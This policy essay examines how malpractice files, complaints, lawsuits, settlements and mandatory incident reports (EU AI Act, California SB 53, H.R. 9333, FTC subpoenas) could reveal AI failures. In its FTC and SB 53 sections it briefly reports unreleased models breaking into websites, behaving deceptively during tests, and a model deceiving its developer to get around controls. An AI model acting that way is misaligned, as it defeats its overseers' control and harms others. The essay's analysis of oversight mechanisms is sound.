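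Schwartz does convincingly explain why suits would reveal what other channels miss. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital found that almost 25% of malpractice claims alleged errors in diagnosis or treatment, compared with 12% of patient complaints and 1.1% of reports in the hospital's incident system. Staff report what they see go wrong, such as a fall, but a missed cancer may not show for a year. A chatbot developer's bug reports probably have a similar gap. They will include crashes and rude answers, but a user who becomes deluded over months of pleasant conversation has no single moment to report.

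The study also contains clear examples of chilling. In South Carolina, the law kept reviews of doctors' work from plaintiffs but not reviews of nurses' work. One hospital there held no nurse reviews, even though its risk manager thought they could be very useful. At another hospital, if a lawsuit led to a new procedure, managers "would not broadcast why". McGregor's remedy could have the same drawback, because an engineer who inherits an expensive test without knowing which failure led to it may see no reason to keep it.

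It is less clear how often fear of lawsuits discourages people from reporting failures. Hyman and Silver, in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (2005), objected that people who say lawsuits make doctors hide medical errors never offer rigorous evidence. Doctors certainly underreport errors, but the research Schwartz reviewed suggests the threat of lawsuits has little to do with it.

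### How anaesthetists used old malpractice files

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries to patients, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999). Their insurance premiums were soaring, so they had a financial reason to find out what was going wrong. Their professional society persuaded insurers to share files on finished malpractice cases. A practising anaesthetist would read each file and extract the facts that mattered to doctors, according to *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, 1986). A file could include medical records, staff statements, expert reviews and summaries of testimony.

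*Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) examined 1,175 claims from 17 insurers, filed between 1974 and 1988, to see whether additional monitoring would have prevented the harm. Reviewers judged that it would have in 31.5% of the 1,097 cases with enough information to decide. In 93% of those preventable cases, they thought a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, used together with a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could have helped. Hospitals could act on this finding, which no single lawsuit could have supported, by buying the devices.

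The American Society of Anesthesiologists had already issued monitoring standards in 1986, and US anaesthesia providers adopted them almost universally, as Islam and Auerbach write in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. The 1989 analysis came too late to have caused the standards, but earlier work on claims may have contributed. In APSF's *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel*, the anaesthetist Ellison Pierce says claims data played a pivotal role in the standards.

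Anaesthesia then appears to have become much safer. Schwartz cites estimates that errors fell from between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000 uses to one in 200,000 about ten years after the project began, although the original estimates were of deaths. APSF (2001) reported fewer claims for death and brain damage in the 1990s than in earlier decades, and smaller payments.

The project can't explain the whole fall in deaths, because oximeters were spreading anyway and drugs, equipment and training were improving. The size of the fall is also in dispute. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse estimated the death rate at about one in 13,000, based partly on his own hospitals' records. A trial of 20,802 patients, published in 1993, found that oximeters detected far more cases of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce deaths or complications overall. However, if anaesthesia killed one patient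 in 10,000, the trial would have included only about two such deaths, too few to reveal a benefit.

The reviewers also knew how badly each case had ended when they judged the care, and APSF reported preliminary research showing that such knowledge strongly biases doctors' opinions. The files probably helped anaesthetists see which injuries to prevent and gave them a strong argument for better monitoring, but they are weak evidence that the project by itself made anaesthesia ten or twenty times safer.

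AI developers would find the method hard to copy. Anaesthetists in different hospitals do similar work, and their insurers held more than a thousand comparable files. There are only dozens of suits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots, and each developer holds its own records. Old cases may also be less useful for AI, because a fault in one model may disappear with the next, whereas an oximeter that would have saved a patient in 1978 was still useful in 1988. But the anaesthetists did show that researchers can learn from confidential legal files without publishing patients' names, which would matter just as much with chat transcripts.

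### Closing complaints or comparing them

User complaints, one of McGregor's "incident analogues", are a safer record for a company than an engineer's analysis, because the customer wrote them and they contain no admission by the company. But a lawyer can still use forty complaints about the same fault to prove that the company knew of it. Rules that make an organisation answer complaints ensure that it has a file on each one, but not that anyone compares the files.

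Police departments are a discouraging example. Every US federal appeals circuit accepts that a city can be liable if its police department fails to investigate citizen complaints. Yet Schwartz reports that investigations have found for decades that departments discourage people from complaining, investigate complaints poorly or not at all, and rarely discipline anyone. An analyst who relied on the resulting files would learn little about why officers misbehave.

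Data protection law has a similar limit. OpenAI sent Arve Hjalmar Holmen a template reply, and the GDPR's one-month deadline for answering each person does not require a company to check whether others have reported the same problem. A support team might close forty complaints about wrong medicine doses with an apology each and never notice that they all followed the same update.

Other rules do require companies to look for patterns. British financial firms must look for root causes shared by different complaints and correct recurring problems. US makers of medical devices must analyse complaints together with other quality data. NHTSA required GM to improve its ability to assess the number or rate of complaints about possible defects and the severity of the consequences. It also barred GM from delaying a meeting on whether to recall a car because the company had not yet found the precise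 cause. Waiting for a precise cause could be a mistake for AI companies too, because their engineers may never fully explain why a model gave a dangerous answer.

An AI developer could compare complaints more easily than a police department can, because software can attach the model version and the conversation to each one. Whether it does depends on the rules and its own priorities. A rule that requires a reply within a month encourages the company to close complaints quickly. The company has more reason to record details that a reply doesn't need if the rules require it to find recurring faults.

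### Legal protection for candid reports

If fear of punishment stops people from reporting mistakes, the law can limit how others use the reports. Under NASA's confidential reporting system, which began in 1976, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the regulator may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

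Someone hurt in a plane crash can still sue the airline, question its staff under oath and demand maintenance records. The law is less settled on whether they can obtain the reports that pilots make to the airline's safety programme. A federal judge gave such reports qualified protection in a suit over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another judge refused to do so after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky.

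Hospitals have stronger protection. Every state shields the reviews in which medical staff judge a colleague's care after something goes wrong, and at least 21 states keep error reports from plaintiffs. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects safety information hospitals share with designated patient safety organisations. According to Schwartz, two hospitals in her study used to limit discussion of open lawsuits, but discussed them more often and in more detail after gaining this protection.

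Injured patients keep their right to their medical records, and their lawyers can question staff and hire experts. But patients may lose access to the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong. Schwartz thinks her findings favour strong protection, but she warns that it could defeat valid claims and that researchers don't yet know how much protection is necessary.

A more serious objection is that a shield can hide a danger that managers know about and have decided to tolerate. If a shield had covered GM's internal investigations, Brooke Melton's parents might never have learned what the company's engineers knew about the ignition switch. Florida's voters responded to this concern in 2004 by giving patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not use the federal Act to withhold them.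 Researchers could test whether disclosure discourages reporting by comparing how often staff reported errors in Florida and in similar states before and after 2004.

Shielding a company's records would hurt AI victims more than it hurts most patients or crash victims. If the old model is no longer available, the developer's test results and internal messages may be the only evidence of how it behaved.

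The aviation model fits AI better if it protects individuals rather than companies. McGregor wants a blameless culture in which people report failures because they expect others to learn from them. NASA's system encourages such reports by protecting pilots from penalties, but it does not protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits. An AI developer could likewise promise not to punish an engineer who admits skipping a safety test, and that need not limit what an injured user could later obtain in court. But the promise would not reduce the company's own fear of being sued, which is the problem McGregor set out to solve.

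## Can complaints, lawsuits and mandatory reports be made to work together?

A company that fears lawsuits won't voluntarily report its worst failures, but a law can require it to. Mandatory incident reporting doesn't depend on a victim noticing the harm, blaming the software and finding a lawyer, and it records every case on the same form. NHTSA's crash order, for example, brought in reports of crashes in sun glare that no Tesla owner had complained about.

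A shared form makes cases easier to compare and can also show how a company behaved. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate entries for when the incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the company realised it had to report it. An official could use these dates to see whether a report was late because of slow detection or slow paperwork. NHTSA had to open an audit to ask Tesla why its reports were late.

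Reports still depend on the company's own judgement. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the "serious incident" threshold uniformly as a key issue. Under the AI Act, the term includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Derek Mobley's lawyers have been trying to find out since 2023 whether Workday's software discriminates. A hiring vendor can hardly answer that question about its own product in 15 days, and it has good reason to avoid concluding that the product discriminates.

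Regulators also have trouble noticing incidents that companies leave out, so the size of the fine matters. Suppose a chatbot developer expects that reporting an incident would add $10 million to its lawsuit costs, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator will discover the incident if it goes unreported. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the expected penalty is $200,000, far too little to make reporting worthwhile. In the EU, fines for most violations of the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine would be €300 million, so a 20% chance of discovery would mean an expected penalty of up to €60 million.

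### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU and California have mandatory reporting laws for AI, while H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would set up a voluntary scheme. The table also includes the AI Act's right to complain.

| | Who reports | What | When | To whom | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI, such as hiring tools | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Article 73 requires no publication |
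| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | A suspected violation of the Act | No deadline | National authority or AI Office | The AI Office's decisions on violations and binding promises |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; the public may also report | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
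| H.R. 9333 (not law) | Anyone who chooses to | Flaws in AI systems, even if harmless so far | No deadline | A national database | For the standards agency NIST to work out |

The duty to report incidents under Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it may have little effect for another year. In July the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules on high-risk AI, including those that define which systems are high-risk. These rules will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. But the amendments change only the dates they specifically address, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Companies therefore have to report incidents involving high-risk systems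 before the rules defining those systems apply, and a regulator would struggle to enforce that duty.

Older products may be exempt even after that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market when they start only if the makers later modify those systems substantially. A vendor that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 and did not change its design might never have to report. Cars and machinery come under separate product laws. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, so the maker of the robotic mower would eventually have to report the girl's injury under those rules.

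Most general chatbots are not high-risk either. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover that duty, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

Once it applies, Article 73 could help preserve evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must investigate a reported incident without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that might affect later work on the cause. This could stop an engineer from retraining the hiring tool before anyone has copied the old version. But the rule covers only changes made during an investigation, so a routine update might still erase the fault.

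Article 85 does not have the GDPR's limit on who can complain, so a recruiter who notices that a tool marks down applicants for career gaps can file a full complaint. But the recruiter is entitled to less than a complainant under the GDPR. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their work, but does not require a decision on each one. The vendor also has few duties to violate until December 2027.

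Complaints about ChatGPT can go directly to the AI Office, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the model it runs on. The office accepts them through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. PPC Land reports that complainants must give their names, while people who work with a developer can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously. An accused company has a right to see much of the office's file, but the amended Act doesn't give complainants the same right.

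California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that few of the harms behind the chatbot lawsuits would count. The definition includes injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows that the catastrophic risk has increased. Adam Raine's death would probably not qualify. The public can also report incidents, but is unlikely to find out that a model has deceived its developer. The state's public records law does not cover the reports, and the state can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual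 revenue.

Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on June 18. Ross's replacement text, offered the same month as the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as something that allows a system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The database could therefore collect near misses, which lawsuits almost never capture. But no company would have to report anything, and NIST would have three years to report to Congress on the program.

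A second bill, the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill has one sponsor and was referred to committee on June 25. The White House's AI task force has moved faster. In October it announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and remediate immediately when an incident occurs, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The mandate may produce fast reports, but they won't be comparable unless companies use the same definitions and fields.

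### Proposals for combining reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by the research group CSET, proposes combining three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to report what they saw. In the screening case, the vendor would have to report proven discrimination, a recruiter could report a low score that someone caught in time, and the rejected applicant could report the rejection she received at midnight.

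A combined system would classify complaints, lawsuits and mandatory reports under one scheme. Dixon and Frase found only two databases that actively collected AI incidents of every kind, and the two were hard to compare because they defined harm differently. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and also produced data that couldn't be compared. An independent agency would investigate the most significant AI incidents and recommend changes, much as the NTSB does for transport.

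The proposal would fill many of the gaps that complaints leave, but it has no separate channel for evidence from lawsuits. Dixon and Frase also leave out companies' own records, such as customer complaints and bug reports. A developer could therefore have forty complaints about one fault, and none would reach the system unless the mandatory rules covered them.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in June 2025, takes a similar view in its chapter on adverse-event reporting. It favours mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a tightly defined set of harms and adjusting the list with experience. Starting with a narrow list is a sensible way to keep a new office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but it can also delay the discovery of unexpected harms, such as delusions after months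 of friendly conversation with a chatbot, which few experts would have listed in 2023.

If the channels recorded the same fields, analysts could also estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 40 serious incidents in a year, the public reports 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers then reported 12 of the public's 30 incidents, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of about 100, of which 42 appear on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but a spectacular failure is likely to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher. Reports also need an incident number, or at least a date and a version, so that analysts can tell when two of them describe the same event.

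### What the FTC demanded from Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi links the investigation to a series of safety incidents involving models the companies had not yet released, some of which broke into websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests. The FTC could ask about these incidents without waiting for a consumer to notice them or sue.

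Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can therefore seek documents and testimony, the main products of pre-trial discovery, without a plaintiff having to survive a motion to dismiss.

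The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which limits what it will learn. It may establish that a company's safety claims did not match its records without explaining why a model broke into a website. Federal law also generally keeps material subpoenaed in such investigations confidential, so engineers elsewhere may see nothing unless the agency sues or publishes its findings.

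The FTC also chooses whom to investigate. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company seems to confirm this. The FTC says it will send demands to more organisations. A reporting law at least applies the same rule to every developer it covers, whatever the government thinks of them.

### Complaints that trigger a technical investigation

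NHTSA already turns clusters of complaints into investigations, as it did when Tesla owners complained about how their cars handled red lights. The AI Office could do the same for chatbots. After an Article 85 complaint, it can request documents and inspect premises even before it opens a formal investigation. It can also order a company to retain data, which would stop the company from deleting logs while officials decide what to do.

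EU law divides complaints about hiring tools among many authorities. A rejected applicant might write to her country's data protection authority or to the authority that enforces the AI Act, which makes at least 54 offices across the 27 member states. If forty people complained about the same tool, each to a different office, no office would see a pattern. To detect such patterns, the authorities would need a shared register, with rules on which personal details it could include.

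Any trigger based on the number of complaints is also easy to abuse. A competitor or campaign group could use AI to write a cluster of complaints in an afternoon. A cluster should therefore trigger a small step, such as a request for the tool's scores by age and sex. If the scores looked normal, the company would have spent a few days' work on a false alarm. Regulators should also run some checks without waiting for a cluster, since New York City received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

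### Court evidence that reaches regulators

Brooke Melton's parents had GM's documents before NHTSA had spotted the pattern, but a protective order kept them from sharing the documents. One sentence in that order could have allowed them to send safety evidence to the agency. In 2016 NHTSA recommended that lawyers and judges include such a sentence in protective orders and settlements, but it could not require them to. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from concealing public hazards, but no general federal law does the same.

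Chatbot cases raise a further difficulty because the United States has no equivalent of NHTSA for AI. The FTC could receive the files, but unlike NHTSA with cars, it cannot order a recall of an unsafe model.

The usual argument for confidentiality applies here too. Companies might fight harder over each document if it could end up with a regulator, and injured families would have to wait longer. Plaintiffs' lawyers may also be reluctant to share documents because they fear harming their clients' cases, as in the Firestone litigation.

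For that reason, it would be better to put the duty on the company. A company that gives a plaintiff evidence of a danger in a product still in use could be required to send the regulator the same evidence in confidence. The family would not have to choose between its own case and other people's safety, though the company would still have a reason to resist producing the evidence.

### Regulators' findings that claimants can use

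Under EU competition law, once a national competition authority's decision that a company broke the rules is final, courts in that country must accept the violation as proven when customers sue for damages. If a similar rule applied to AI, the rejected applicant would not have to pay an expert to prove what a regulator had already found, but she would still have to show that the violation harmed her.

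The amended AI Act helps only a little with this. The AI Office must publish the main content of its decisions on violations, and a claimant could cite one to show that a product broke a mandatory safety rule. But the office may use the information it collects under its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act, so she could not count on getting the test results behind the decision. The office can also close a case by accepting a company's promises and making them binding, which would leave her without a finding that the company had done anything wrong.

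US courts can often admit the factual findings of official investigations, but the law bars the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash from suits for damages. This rule makes sense because, if those conclusions could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies would have lawyers contest every step of the investigation, and engineers would say as little as possible.

Separating facts from conclusions would preserve much of the benefit. The NTSB lets people in lawsuits use its investigators' factual reports. Data on speed and pedal position from a crash like the one in Katy could help either side, and a court would still decide who was legally responsible. An investigator of AI failures could likewise release the model version, the logs and the results of repeated tests, and keep its opinion about the cause for engineers and regulators.

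### Settlements that leave a record

When Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia, the public lost the chance to learn what the company's files contained. The two sides could have kept the settlement amount secret and still filed a short standard record listing the product version, the kind of harm, the conditions of use, the suspected cause and any repair.

Two US laws already require reports about some legal claims that end in payment. Since 1990, insurers and others who pay malpractice settlements on behalf of doctors have had to report them to a national data bank, and researchers can use a version without names. Makers of consumer products must notify the federal product safety regulator if, within a set two-year period, three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries involving the same model end in settlements or judgments for the plaintiffs. An AI developer could avoid reaching three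 by giving each update a new name, so a similar rule for AI would have to count lawsuits by product and record the version separately.

Extending this to AI would take new legislation, because a settlement is a private contract that judges don't usually have to approve. Judges generally do have to approve settlements of children's claims and class actions, so legislators could start with those, which would cover some of the chatbot suits.

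Companies might also fill in the form without revealing anything, as GM did when it listed the component in Melton's death as "Unknown". Malpractice lawyers found that nobody has to report a doctor to the data bank if the plaintiff drops the doctor from the suit and the hospital pays. And some victims would receive less money, because companies pay partly for secrecy when they settle confidentially.

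The mandatory fields should therefore be ones an official can check, such as the date, the version and whether the company later changed the product. The cause could be optional, since the two sides will often disagree about it. A researcher who found six settlements over the same version of a chatbot would know which version to test, even if none of them stated a cause.
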